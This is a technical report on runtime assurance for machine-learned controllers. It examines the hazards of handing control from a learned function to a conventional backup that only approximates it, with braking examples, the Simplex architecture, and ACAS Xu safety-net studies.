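# Switching Between a Learned Function and a Backup That Only Approximates It

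## Why the switch itself can be unsafe

Runtime assurance is a way of building a safety-critical system around a part that engineers cannot fully verify. The unverified part runs in normal conditions. When a monitor detects signs of trouble, a switch hands over to a simpler part that engineers trust more. The idea predates modern machine learning, but neural networks have made it more attractive. A network may fly, steer or recognise obstacles better than conventional software, but nobody can provide the evidence of safety that regulators expect for equipment that could kill people.

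Such a system has four parts. The *learned function* is the machine-learned part that normally does the job (aviation texts usually call it the complex function). The *backup* is a conventionally built function that takes over from it. The *monitor* uses inputs, outputs or the state of the system to decide whether the learned function may stay in control, and the *switch* carries out that decision. The *switching boundary* is the set of conditions at which control passes from one function to the other.

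Checking the learned function and the backup separately can miss accidents caused by switching between them, even if each is safe alone. The backup often behaves differently from the learned function. It may brake less hard or respond a little later, so it matters where and when the handover happens.

### The two patterns behind the design

Aircraft designers had versions of this arrangement long before they had neural networks. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) examine how using a neural network as the complicated part affects the patterns in ARP 4754. ARP 4754 is the industry's recommended practice for developing civil aircraft, and its first version dates from 1996.

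Fenn and colleagues take as their baseline a single channel, where one function does the job alone and must meet every safety requirement itself. This suits machine learning poorly at present. They find no broadly accepted way to work out how often a learned component will fail, and no agreed way to show that its developers were rigorous enough. They think a single channel might be acceptable when little depends on it, but probably not when the stakes are higher.

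The first of the two older patterns, *active-monitor parallel design*, guards against wrong output. A monitor runs beside the complex function and can disconnect its output or mark it as invalid for downstream components. In the simplest form, the monitor checks only the inputs and rejects the output when the inputs fall outside the range in which engineers expect a good answer. No other component then takes over the function. This is acceptable on the assumption that losing the function is less of a concern than getting a wrong result from it.

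*Backup parallel design* deals with lost output by keeping a second function ready to take over when the first one stops. There is no separate monitor, so the first function has to detect its own failure, suspend itself and alert the backup. That can be reasonable for conventional software, but it is hard for a learned function because a network's wrong answer can look no different from a right one. Fenn and colleagues know of only limited evidence that the ordinary software around a network can diagnose such errors.

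The modern design combines the two patterns, using an external monitor to detect trouble and a conventional backup to take over. It concentrates on wrong output because that is usually harder to detect than lost output. The monitor can observe the learned function's inputs, its outputs, or both. It can also use its own sensor to check for conditions that engineers already know are bad for the network, such as low light for a camera system trained in good visibility. In that case, the monitor is checking whether the system is still inside its *operating domain*, the conditions in which the learned function is supposed to work.

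In aviation, each part of a system has an *assurance level*, from A, the most rigorous, to E, that determines how carefully engineers must develop it. The level depends on the harm a failure could do. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, counts both loss of function and malfunction as failure. It sorts failure conditions into five classes: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic, the last meaning multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. For software, the DO-178C guidance pairs these classes with levels, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, as *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives flight controls and autopilots as examples of level A, braking systems of level B and flight management systems of level C. An assurance level describes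 how hard the developers worked to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and implementation. It is separate from the FAA's target for how often catastrophic failures may happen, which is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. Much of the appeal of the combined pattern is that a small monitor and a simple backup can take the demanding level while the learned function gets a lower one.

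### The argument of Fenn and colleagues

The argument that the switch is itself a hazard takes only a few sentences in the 2023 paper, and each step is fairly modest.

If the designers installed a learned function to get more capability than conventional software could give them, we can reasonably infer that the backup, which is conventional software, may not replicate it exactly. At best, the backup approximates what the learned function would have done.

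The backup and the learned function may have a *value difference*, where they give different outputs for the same situation, a *timing difference*, where one has a longer delay, updates less often or works from older data, or both. Safety engineers already know these categories from hazard-analysis methods such as SHARD (a set of guidewords for thinking through software failures), which they use to consider what happens if an output has the wrong value or comes early or late. They normally apply these methods to a part that has failed, but a backup can fully meet its specification and still brake later and more gently than the function it replaces.

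Fenn and colleagues conclude from this that switching behaviour in the relevant parts of the operating domain "may itself be a safety property". A safety property is something that must hold for the system to be safe, so someone has to state it and verify it. A handover changes little where the two functions would do nearly the same thing, but elsewhere it changes how the whole system behaves, at a moment when something is assumed to be going wrong already. Testing each function separately will not reveal this problem.

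Knowledge of where a network performs badly comes largely from the people who train and test it. They could therefore end up defining the switching property during machine-learning development, with less rigour than the monitor's assurance level demands. Even a monitor built to the highest standard would then correctly enforce a boundary set by a less careful process. Fenn and colleagues add that current practice assumes a monitor costs much less to develop and assure than the function it watches, and they doubt that this will be easy to achieve here.

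The argument that the switch itself may be unsafe rests on basic principles and includes no accident, simulation or flight test in which a handover of this kind did harm. In some systems it cannot do harm, because the backup can cope from every state in which a switch could happen. The argument therefore gives engineers something to check in each design, but it does not establish that most designs have the problem.

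### A braking example

In a hypothetical example of how switching could cause harm, a vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The learned function brakes hard after a short delay, and the backup brakes more gently after a longer one. The stopping distance for each is the distance covered during the delay plus the distance covered while braking, or v·t + v²/(2a) for speed v, delay t and deceleration a.

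| | Learned function | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| Distance covered during the delay | 2 m | 6 m |
| Deceleration | 8 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| Distance covered while braking | 25 m | 40 m |
| Total stopping distance | 27 m | 46 m |

Now suppose the obstacle is 30 m away, neither function has started to brake, and low sun shines into the camera. The monitor detects that the vehicle has left the learned function's operating domain and switches to the backup. Without the switch, the learned function would have stopped the vehicle 3 m short of the obstacle. Under the backup, the vehicle travels 6 m before the brakes take effect, which leaves 24 m when it needs 40 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 24), or about 12.6 m/s (roughly 45 km/h).

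The vehicle hits the obstacle even though every part works as its designers intended. The backup stops the vehicle in 46 m, as specified, the monitor detects the glare, and the switch works. A reviewer who read a test report for each part would find no fault.

The example also shows the effect of each kind of difference separately. If the backup braked as hard as the learned function but responded more slowly, the vehicle would need 31 m to stop and would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. If the backup responded just as quickly but braked at only 5 m/s², the vehicle would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. The value difference causes most of the damage in this case, although an extra delay of a fifth of a second is enough to cause a collision by itself.

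The switch was a mistake only if the learned function would have coped with the glare. If it was about to fail to detect the obstacle, the vehicle would have struck it at 20 m/s, and the backup removed 60 per cent of the energy from the crash. If the alarm was false, the handover turned a safe stop into a serious collision. The monitor cannot distinguish between these two cases. However, the designers can work out in advance that, at 20 m/s, only the learned function can stop the vehicle in time when the obstacle is between 27 m and 46 m away. If the backup takes over in that range, the vehicle will crash, whatever the reason for the switch.

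At a walking pace of 2 m/s, the problem nearly vanishes. The learned function needs 0.45 m to stop and the backup needs 1 m, so a badly placed switch matters only in the last metre. The danger therefore depends on the part of the operating domain, and the same two functions and monitor can be harmless in a car park but dangerous on a main road.

### Must the backup be equivalent?

Many control engineers would say that a backup should be safe and doesn't need to approximate the learned function. They work in the tradition of the *Simplex architecture*, in which a decision module chooses between a high-performance controller and a safe controller, which correspond to the learned function and the backup. The architecture was first used to try out new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems, and to update control software while the system was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex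 Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). A backup for that purpose doesn't need to do the job well. It typically carries out a simple halt procedure or some other safe operation from classical control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a fallback that guarantees safety, potentially with lower performance.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) state most directly, in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, that Simplex does not require the two controllers to provide equivalent functionality. They consider this asymmetry fundamental to the design. The safe controller is deliberately less capable so that engineers can analyse it. It might brake in an emergency, hover, abort a landing or hold the vehicle to a low speed. It must provide a simple, verified way to keep the system safe or make it safe again.

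There are good reasons to use a backup that only approximates the learned function. One that matched it in everything would probably be as hard to verify, which would defeat its purpose. Fenn and colleagues also see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, and cite work by Burns and colleagues on automatic ground-collision avoidance. In their slides for *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023) allow that the alternative function "may or may not be a full functional equivalent". In the paper, they accept that a "limp home" backup may be enough in some contexts, depending partly on how often it will have to run.

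The difficulty lies in what "safe" means for a backup. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois set out the principle behind Simplex in 2001 under the name "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with a sorting program in which a fast routine that nobody can verify runs alongside a slow, verified one. A small verified program checks whether the fast routine's list is in order. If it is not, or if a timer runs out first, the slow routine sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, and switching only makes the sorting take longer.

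Switching is easier in sorting because the list does not change while the programs work on it, so the slow routine starts from the same problem as the fast one. A vehicle keeps moving, and by the time its backup takes over, the problem may have become one that the backup cannot solve. Sha gives another reason why physical systems are different, which is that it may be impossible to tell whether a controller's command is correct. He therefore accepts a command if the resulting state stays within the stability margin and rejects it if it might lead to instability. The safety of this method depends on knowing where that margin lies.

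Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller is simpler and engineers understand it well, but the normal controller delivers better control over a wide range of conditions. Sha's condition for combining them is that the aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope while the normal controller is flying it.

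The formal version of that condition uses a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the backup, taking over now, can keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the region so that a backup starting from any state inside it keeps the system inside it, allowing for physical inertia. The guarantee covers only those starting states. A vehicle doing 20 m/s at 30 m from an obstacle is outside the region for a backup that needs 46 m. The collision is therefore not a counterexample to Simplex, because a proper Simplex monitor would have acted earlier.

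Under that defence, engineers no longer have to show that the two functions do the same thing, but they do have to show that control always passes to the backup early enough for it to keep the system safe. This is a known difficulty with the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* notes that the switching rule has to be redesigned for every use case, and *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) names the decision logic as one of the architecture's two key challenges, along with sudden transitions between the controllers. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires heavy verification of the backup, the boundary monitor and the decision logic. It also describes another school that assumes nothing about the backup's safety beforehand, and has the system compute safe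 trajectories as it runs and fall back on the latest one whenever necessary. Even then, engineers have to be sure that the stored trajectory is safe from the system's current state.

Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what the boundary is for. In Simplex it marks the limit of what the backup can recover from, while in the pattern that worries Fenn and colleagues it marks where the learned function performs badly. These two boundaries need not coincide. Glare on a camera may be an excellent reason to distrust a network, but it doesn't indicate whether the backup can still stop the car. Since glare can come at any distance, a monitor that reacts to it is safe only if the vehicle was already staying where the backup could stop it in time. At 20 m/s with these brakes, that means slowing down before coming within 46 m of the obstacle.

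This limits the capability that justified the learned function. A learned driver could still give a smoother ride or waste less energy while it keeps its distance, much as the 777's normal controller can offer better control inside the older controller's envelope. But the system can never plan to rely on the learned driver's ability to stop in 27 m.

Full equivalence would avoid the sacrifice, and Fenn and colleagues discuss a design that comes close to requiring it. Damour and colleagues (2021) built a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in which neural networks handle most situations and a conventional lookup table handles those where the networks are known to perform poorly. The table must be correct on the inputs it handles, and the two must agree on some shared part of the domain, an agreement that Damour and colleagues established by formal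 verification. Fenn and colleagues argue that a backup of this kind must in principle be able to do the whole job. The networks are still useful in this case because they take appreciably less memory and power than the table. A fully equivalent backup is not available to designers who chose a learned function because no conventional one could match it.

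## Measuring how the backup differs from the learned function

When the backup only approximates the learned function, engineers first need to divide the operating domain into regions and record how much the two functions differ in each. The regions can be defined by speed, distance, visibility or anything else that changes the behaviour of either function. A single figure for the whole domain isn't enough, because the difference can vary widely. In the braking example, the two functions were nearly interchangeable at walking pace but dangerously different at 20 m/s.

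Engineers should compare the two functions' outputs for the same situation, which does not always mean the same input, because a backup often has its own sensors. If the backup uses a laser scanner and engineers test both functions on one recorded camera image, they will miss every difference caused by the change of sensor.

### Value difference

Many outputs are continuous, such as a steering angle or a braking demand. If u_L(x) is the learned function's output in situation x and u_B(x) is the backup's, the value difference is

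d(x) = u_B(x) − u_L(x)

The size of d shows how much the output would change if control passed at that moment. Its sign shows the direction of the change, which often decides whether the change is dangerous. A backup that brakes 3 m/s² less hard than the learned function is a problem when there is an obstacle ahead, while braking 3 m/s² harder is a problem when a lorry is following closely.

The mean difference between the backup and the learned function can be zero even if the backup brakes too gently in half of the situations and too hard in the other half. For each region, it is more useful to record the largest difference in each direction and the situation that produced it. If the output has several parts, such as speed and turning rate, each part needs its own record.

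Other outputs are discrete. A collision-avoidance system may choose from a short list of advisories, and one advisory can't be subtracted from another. The obvious measure is the disagreement rate, the share of situations in which the two functions choose differently, but it treats all disagreements as equally serious. ACAS Xu, for example, has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. Two functions can therefore disagree in 20 ways. In four of them, the functions differ only in how hard to turn. In eight, one function outputs a turn and the other outputs clear of conflict. In the remaining eight, they output turns in opposite directions.

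Cases where the backup and the learned function give opposite advice should be counted separately, because switching between them can be dangerous even when following either one throughout would be safe. For example, an aircraft can often pass an intruder on either side. But if it has been turning left for several seconds when the backup takes over and commands a right turn, it may lose the separation it has gained and swing back towards the intruder.

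### Timing difference

The backup and the learned function can differ in timing in several ways. *Delay* is the time between taking a measurement and producing an output from it. *Update rate* is how often a new output appears. *Data age* is how old the measurement is when the output takes effect, so it includes any time between producing the output and using it. The two functions may also lack *synchronisation*, so that they take measurements or produce outputs at different moments even if they run at the same rate.

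A function's slowest response time is one full update period plus the delay, because an event just after one measurement can't be detected until the next. With a delay of 50 ms, a function that runs 50 times a second responds within 70 ms, and one that runs ten times a second may need 150 ms. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 1.4 m in 70 ms and 3 m in 150 ms.

The backup and the learned function can also give different values because one is using older data. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s straight toward a stationary obstacle, and two identical programs measure the distance to it. If one program's data is 100 ms older, their answers will differ by 2 m. Engineers who log outputs without the time of the underlying measurement might spend weeks adjusting the programs' logic to fix a difference caused by the age of the data.

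Poor synchronisation matters mostly at the handover. For example, the learned function and the backup might each produce an output every 100 ms, with the backup running 60 ms behind. If the system switches just after the backup has produced an output and waits for the next one, the actuators hold the learned function's last command for about 160 ms instead of the usual 100 ms.

Researchers at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa have published measured delays for a system of this type. Their design, described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (preprint September 2025, journal article 2026), puts both functions on one chip but in separate *domains*. The rich domain runs the neural network under Linux, which the team trusts for neither its timing nor its safety. The safe domain runs the sensing, the actuation, the monitor and the backup. A hypervisor, a thin layer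 of software beneath both operating systems, keeps the domains apart and carries messages between them.

The team first tried it on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that stays upright only while a motor keeps moving the arm beneath it. The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. In 10,000 samples, a round trip from the safe domain to the network, including the network's calculation, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds. The slowest trip took almost 14 times as long as the fastest and left only 24 microseconds of the 4 ms control period. The network had only 769 parameters. The team notes that graphics processors, which larger networks usually need, shorten the average response time but make delays much more variable.

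Those figures describe the learned function's path. The article does not directly measure the timing difference between the two controllers, but it can be roughly estimated from the design. The backup calculates its command inside the task that reads the sensors, where the listed steps take a few microseconds each. The network takes longer, so the command that the task reads from it will normally be based on a measurement from an earlier period, at least 4 ms old. The team also averages each network command with the previous one to smooth the motion, which adds roughly another 2 ms of lag. The backup in this system therefore uses newer data than the network, the reverse of the braking example, so engineers should measure which function is slower rather than assume it.

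The safe domain also switches when the monitor finds that the network hasn't delivered a fresh message, which is a sign that Linux has overrun its deadline. This is a sensible safeguard, but it means that some handovers will happen when the last learned command is already stale.

The team's second test vehicle was a small rover that drives down a corridor. Its laser scanner delivers data ten times a second, so everything runs on a 100 ms period. A small message's round trip between the domains took 10 microseconds or less in more than 99 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is negligible compared with that period. The scanner is the bottleneck for both functions. The rover travels 30 cm between scans at its top speed of about 3 m/s, whichever function controls it.

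The rover also shows how a value difference can stay hidden. Its backup caps the speed at 1.5 m/s when a wall or obstacle is fairly near and at 1 m/s when it is nearer, and stops the rover when it is nearer still. The network never outputs a speed above 1 m/s, so in ordinary driving the caps change nothing and the two functions appear to agree until the emergency stop. Measurements from normal runs alone would have put the difference close to zero. When the team doubled the network's output to imitate a cyber-attack, the caps took effect on the bends and even on the straight.

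### Memory, and what other systems expect

Two functions can give the same output now and different outputs a second later because they have stored different information. A controller may hold a running total of past errors, a tracking program keeps a history of each object it has detected, and a filter blends new measurements with old ones. If the backup has been idle, its stored information may be missing or out of date when it takes over. ACAS Xu stores only the previous advisory, but its next choice depends on it. A backup that has stored "clear of conflict" as the last advisory may choose differently from one that has stored the left turn already under way.

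Engineers can measure how much of the difference comes from memory by running the backup twice from the same moment, once after it has been following the situation in the background and once from a cold start, and comparing the two runs. Preventing this difference from causing a jolt is part of designing the transition.

The rest of the vehicle may also rely on the learned function's performance. A route planner may depend on a certain speed, or a following-distance function may depend on short stopping distances. If the backup can't deliver these, the other systems need a signal that the handover has happened and time to adjust. A record of the difference should therefore list every system that uses the output and what each one depends on. A half-metre difference in estimated position might be harmless to the steering but too large for a parking function, and a record that left out the parking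 function would miss this.

### Applying the guidewords to the switch

Engineers can also apply the SHARD guidewords to switching itself by treating it as a service that should give control to the right function at the right time.

| Guideword | How the switch goes wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The monitor asks for a handover but control stays where it is, or neither function's output reaches the actuators | The vehicle follows an output that the monitor has rejected, or follows nothing |
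| Commission | Control passes to the backup although the learned function was coping | A safe stop becomes a collision if the backup needs more room |
| Early | Control passes before the backup has current data in its memory | The backup's first commands rest on an old picture of the situation |
| Late | Control passes after the vehicle has left the recoverable region | The backup meets its specification and the accident happens anyway |
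| Value | Control passes on time, but the backup starts in the wrong mode or from the wrong output | The steering or braking demand jumps |

The measurements indicate which rows matter most in a given region. When the value difference is large, errors of commission do more harm, because each false alarm replaces a good response with a much worse one. When the backup is slow to respond, there is less room for a late switch.

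### The ACAS Xu hybrid

The most thorough measurement of this kind concerns ACAS Xu. Once a second, the system takes the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, both speeds and the time until the two lose vertical separation. It then looks up the expected penalty for each of five advisories in precomputed tables and picks the advisory with the lowest. The tables need about 4 GB of memory, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a current GE Aerospace flight management computer has 512 MB.

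Researchers have long tried to compress such tables, and *Policy Compression* proposed ways to do it for the whole ACAS X family. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, by Damour and colleagues, describes a hybrid whose backup is a *safety net*, an extract of the original tables for the places where the networks can't be trusted. A check module looks up the current situation to decide whether the extract or a network supplies the advisory.

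Here the learned function is the approximation, and the backup is a piece of the original. Damour and colleagues could therefore train and test the networks on the same data, the complete tables. That would normally be bad practice, because a network can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones, but they wanted the networks to memorise the tables.

To find where the networks go wrong, the team divided the space of situations into boxes, using the tables' own grid values as the edges. Each box contains a continuous range of distances, directions and headings, and the tables give an advisory at each of its corners. The test for a box l is

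decisions_NN(l) ⊆ decisions_LUT(l)

The left side is the set of advisories that the network could give anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set that the lookup table gives for the box. If the table gives "weak left" and "strong left" at the corners, a network that can only produce "weak left" in the box passes. If the network could also produce "clear of conflict" somewhere in the box, it fails, and the box goes into the safety net.

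The team used formal verification because a network could give a wrong output between sampled points in a box. The verification had two stages. First, DeepPoly, a fast tool, calculates a set that is certain to include every output the network can produce in the box, but may include others. If the whole set fits within the table's advisories, the box passes. If it doesn't, the result is unknown, and one of two slower, exact solvers, Reluplex or Planet, checks the box. For the 304,000 boxes in the study, the first stage took about 15 minutes for each set of networks and the second took between 48 and 63 hours. The slower solvers were mostly needed where a mistake matters most, in boxes where ACAS Xu orders an avoidance manoeuvre.

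The number of failed boxes is less certain. Each takes 24 bytes to store. Damour and colleagues give 974 kB for a set of networks from earlier research, or roughly 40,000 boxes. For each of their own two best designs they give only about 4 kB, which would be fewer than 200 boxes, but Christensen and colleagues attribute much larger figures of 162 kB and 39 kB to the same study. By any of these figures, the safety net is far smaller than 4 GB.

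Reported sizes for the networks also conflict. Christensen and colleagues report 122 MB and 218 MB for the two designs, while the Toulouse AI institute ANITI reports in its slides *CertifAI* (2023) that replacing the tables with networks cuts the memory from 4 GB to 3 MB. A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. A network with five inputs, six layers of 50 neurons and five outputs has 13,305 parameters, so 45 of them at four bytes per parameter take about 2.4 MB. The networks therefore reduce memory by a factor of at least 18 and perhaps more than 1,000.

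In this design, switching does almost no harm, because the network is used only where its advisory is one the table would also allow. This guarantee is slightly weaker than full equality. In about 87 per cent of boxes, the table has a single advisory, and a network that passes there must match it exactly. In the rest, the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them at any point in the box. The real system uses the advisory at the nearest grid point, whereas a network could answer "strong left" right beside a corner marked "weak left" and still pass if another corner is marked "strong left".

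The study also covers only horizontal manoeuvres and assumes that vertical separation has already been lost. It fixes the two aircraft at 438 and 414 ft/s, on the grounds that this is the worst case most of the time and that slower aircraft usually get similar advice. "Most of the time" is a weak basis for a safety guarantee, and extending the result to other speeds takes far more computing. The most important limit is that the method needs a trusted reference. Regulators already accept the tables, so agreement with them counts as correctness. Pagetti (2022) calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation (surrogate model with golden truth)" in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, slides from the group behind the study.

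The box test is an *open-loop* check, meaning that it covers one answer to one situation. It doesn't cover a whole encounter, in which each advisory moves the aircraft and so changes the next situation. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, point out that most verification research on these networks covers only open-loop properties. Damour and colleagues also simulated encounters to compare the hybrid with the original tables, partly because they expected regulators to want more than a proof about boxes.

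### Later work on safety nets

Some of the original team later developed the certification argument in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022). They warned that parts of it might have to change once the aviation standard for machine learning was final. Other work tested whether the method would scale. ANITI reports results for several sets of networks on the same 304,000 boxes. The early networks passed on 84 per cent of the boxes after five days of computing, and the best set passed on 94 per cent after 17 hours.

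ANITI also let both speeds vary, which multiplies the number of boxes by 121, to about 36.8 million. Verifying the early networks would have taken more than a year. The two sets that finished took 3 and 29 days and passed on about 93 per cent of the boxes, close to the earlier result. The remaining 7 per cent is around 2.5 million boxes. A five-dimensional box takes 40 bytes by the same storage method, so listing them would need about 100 MB. The safety net would then probably be most of the system rather than a small addition to the networks.

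Christensen and colleagues found something similar using simplified open-source versions of the collision-avoidance logic, one horizontal and one vertical. They compared network and table at every grid point instead of proving anything about boxes. Their networks got at least 97 per cent of the points right. The networks and a lookup table for their errors together reduced the size of the horizontal system by almost three orders of magnitude and the vertical one by more than one. In the vertical system, the lookup table took up more space than the network. They released their code, which the earlier study had not done.

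Comparing points is simpler and gives exact agreement on the grid, but unlike the box proofs, it doesn't cover the space between grid points. The horizontal version again fixes both speeds, this time at 200 ft/s. The full specifications for the real systems are up to four orders of magnitude larger than these test versions, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works at full size.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful result for anyone planning their own measurement. Five of the widely used early networks agreed with the table 92 to 99 per cent of the time when the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time when it was a turn.

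An overall score would have hidden this difference. The first network scored 97.8 per cent on the clear situations and 57.4 per cent on the others. If 95 per cent of all situations were clear, its combined score would be 95.8 per cent, even though it gets more than two in five avoidance decisions wrong. The separate scores still treat a weak left turn in place of a strong one the same as a turn in the opposite direction. Engineers could measure the errors better by looking up the cost of each wrong advisory, since the original tables store a cost for every advisory. Many mismatches at very short range might be minor, because Damour and colleagues found that the costs of the different advisories are close together there.

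Boniol and colleagues go further and conclude from their figures that the networks should be dropped. They compress the tables with binary decision diagrams, graphs that merge repeated patterns of yes-or-no tests without losing any advisories. If an exact version fits in the available memory, the system needs neither a learned function nor a switch, which removes the risk of errors in either. The argument is strong wherever a complete conventional solution already exists and its only drawback is size.

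### Two driving stacks with no reference

There is no table of correct answers for driving through a city. At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA presented a driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs two driving stacks in parallel. One is an end-to-end model, a learned function that turns sensor data into a driving plan without separate hand-built stages. The other is a classical stack, which NVIDIA describes as a source of redundancy and safety guardrails.

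Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, said in his keynote that a policy and safety evaluator determines which of the two drives the car. The learned model drives if the evaluator finds that it can handle the situation with confidence. Otherwise, control goes back to the classical stack, which Huang presented as simpler and safer. In this report's terms, the evaluator is the monitor and the classical stack is the backup.

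The presentation left out most of what a reviewer would need. Huang did not explain how the evaluator measures confidence or what its threshold is. He gave no figures for how far the two stacks' plans diverge, in which conditions they diverge most, or how long a handover takes. NVIDIA may well have measured all of this internally, but running two stacks side by side is not in itself evidence that the car can switch safely between them, particularly in the middle of a manoeuvre.

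Engineers can still measure the difference without a reference by feeding both stacks the same recorded drives and comparing the planned positions one, two and three seconds ahead, though they can't treat either plan as the right answer. Suppose a van blocks half the lane. The learned model plans to pull out and pass it, and the classical stack plans to stop behind it. The plans differ by several metres after a few seconds, and both are safe. But switching to the classical stack when the car is already halfway past the van might be unsafe, if the classical stack then stops in the oncoming lane.

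The comparison therefore needs a second step that scores each plan on an independent measure, such as the smallest gap it leaves to other road users, and then scores the handover on the same measure in simulation, with the backup taking over at many different points in the manoeuvre. Recorded drives alone aren't enough to test the handover, because they show the situations that the learned model got the car into but not what would have happened next if the classical stack had taken over.

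## Setting the boundary by what the backup can recover from

To decide how early the backup must take over, engineers need to work out exactly which states belong to the recoverable region.

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the region in a form that a computer can check. C is the set of safe states, and S₀ is a smaller set in which the backup can keep the system indefinitely, such as standing still away from traffic. A state x is recoverable if the backup, starting from x, keeps the system inside C for a time T and has it inside S₀ at the end:

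R = {x ∈ C : φ_t(x) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T, and φ_T(x) ∈ S₀}

Here φ_t(x) is the state of the system after the backup has controlled it for t seconds. The definition includes S₀ because every prediction covers only a finite time. A car that is clear of an obstacle after three seconds of braking could still hit it in the fourth, unless it has already stopped.

### The switching rule

If the monitor waits until the system reaches the edge of R, the handover comes too late. The monitor checks the system only at intervals, and the backup takes time to act, which is one part of the timing difference. Call the interval between checks T_m and the takeover delay T_d. When the monitor lets the learned function continue, its next chance to intervene comes T_m later, and the backup takes effect T_d after that. The monitor therefore has to look ahead by Δ = T_m + T_d. It may leave the learned function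 in control at state x only if

Reach≤Δ(x) ∩ U = ∅ and Reach=Δ(x) ⊆ R

U is the set of unsafe states. Reach≤Δ(x) contains every state the system could pass through in the next Δ seconds, whatever the learned function does. Reach=Δ(x) contains every state the system could be in after exactly Δ seconds. R is defined from the moment the backup takes effect, so the takeover delay counts only once.

This is the switching logic of the Simplex architecture with a takeover delay added. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) states the rule for a single control period and assumes that the backup acts immediately.

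The rule works because passing one check makes it safe to wait until the next. If the next check fails and the monitor starts a handover, the system will still be inside R when the backup takes effect, whatever the learned function does until then. The only other requirement is that the system starts in a state that passes the check.

With this rule in force, the monitor can also switch safely at any check for some other reason, such as glare on a camera.

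### The braking example with every delay included

In the braking example, the backup needs 46 m to stop from 20 m/s, assuming the monitor switches at exactly the right moment. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s, the vehicle may travel another 2 m before the next check, which moves the boundary to 48 m.

Both figures are for a vehicle that holds its speed until the backup brakes. But a learned function that has failed to detect the obstacle might accelerate. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², the boundary moves to about 53.2 m.

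| | Perfectly timed switch | Check every 0.1 s | Check every 0.1 s, with acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the backup brakes | 0.3 s | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 20 × 0.3 = 6 m | 20 × 0.4 = 8 m | 20 × 0.4 + ½ × 3 × 0.4² = 8.24 m |
| Speed when braking begins | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 + 3 × 0.4 = 21.2 m/s |
| Distance covered while braking at 5 m/s² | 20² ÷ 10 = 40 m | 40 m | 21.2² ÷ 10 = 44.94 m |
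| Total | 46 m | 48 m | 53.2 m |

The acceleration adds only 0.24 m to the distance covered before braking, but almost 5 m to the braking distance, which grows with the square of the speed.

For any speed v, with acceleration a before the handover and braking b after it, the boundary is

D(v) = vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)² / (2b)

This gives 16.8 m at 10 m/s and 109.6 m at 30 m/s, so the monitor has to check both distance and speed. Engineers must also add a margin for measurement error. If the distance sensor can be wrong by a metre, the boundary moves out by a metre.

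Designers can bring the boundary closer by controlling what happens during the takeover delay. Suppose the monitor checks each command from the learned function before passing it on, and the switch keeps applying the last approved command until the backup takes effect. The monitor can then predict the vehicle's motion for the whole 0.4 s. If the approved command is to hold speed, the boundary is back at 48 m.

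### Calculating the region in advance

For a car braking in a straight line, one formula is enough to describe the region of states the backup can recover from. An aircraft or a robot has more state variables and usually no such formula, so engineers have to compute the region.

The most exact method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the largest possible safe set. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that it needs a trustworthy model of the whole system and that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid values per variable, two variables give 10,000 grid points and six give a trillion.

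Other reachability methods follow whole sets of states forward in time and check that each set stays safe. They must enclose each set in a shape simple enough to compute with, which adds states that the system could never reach. The *wrapping effect* is the buildup of these extra states from step to step, and it makes the calculated recoverable region smaller than the real one. Splitting the states into small cells reduces the problem but takes more computation.

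In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) report computing times for a small delivery robot with just two state variables, its distance from the path and its heading error. Calculating the regions took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup. Once the regions were stored, the robot's decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, out of a control period of 50 ms.

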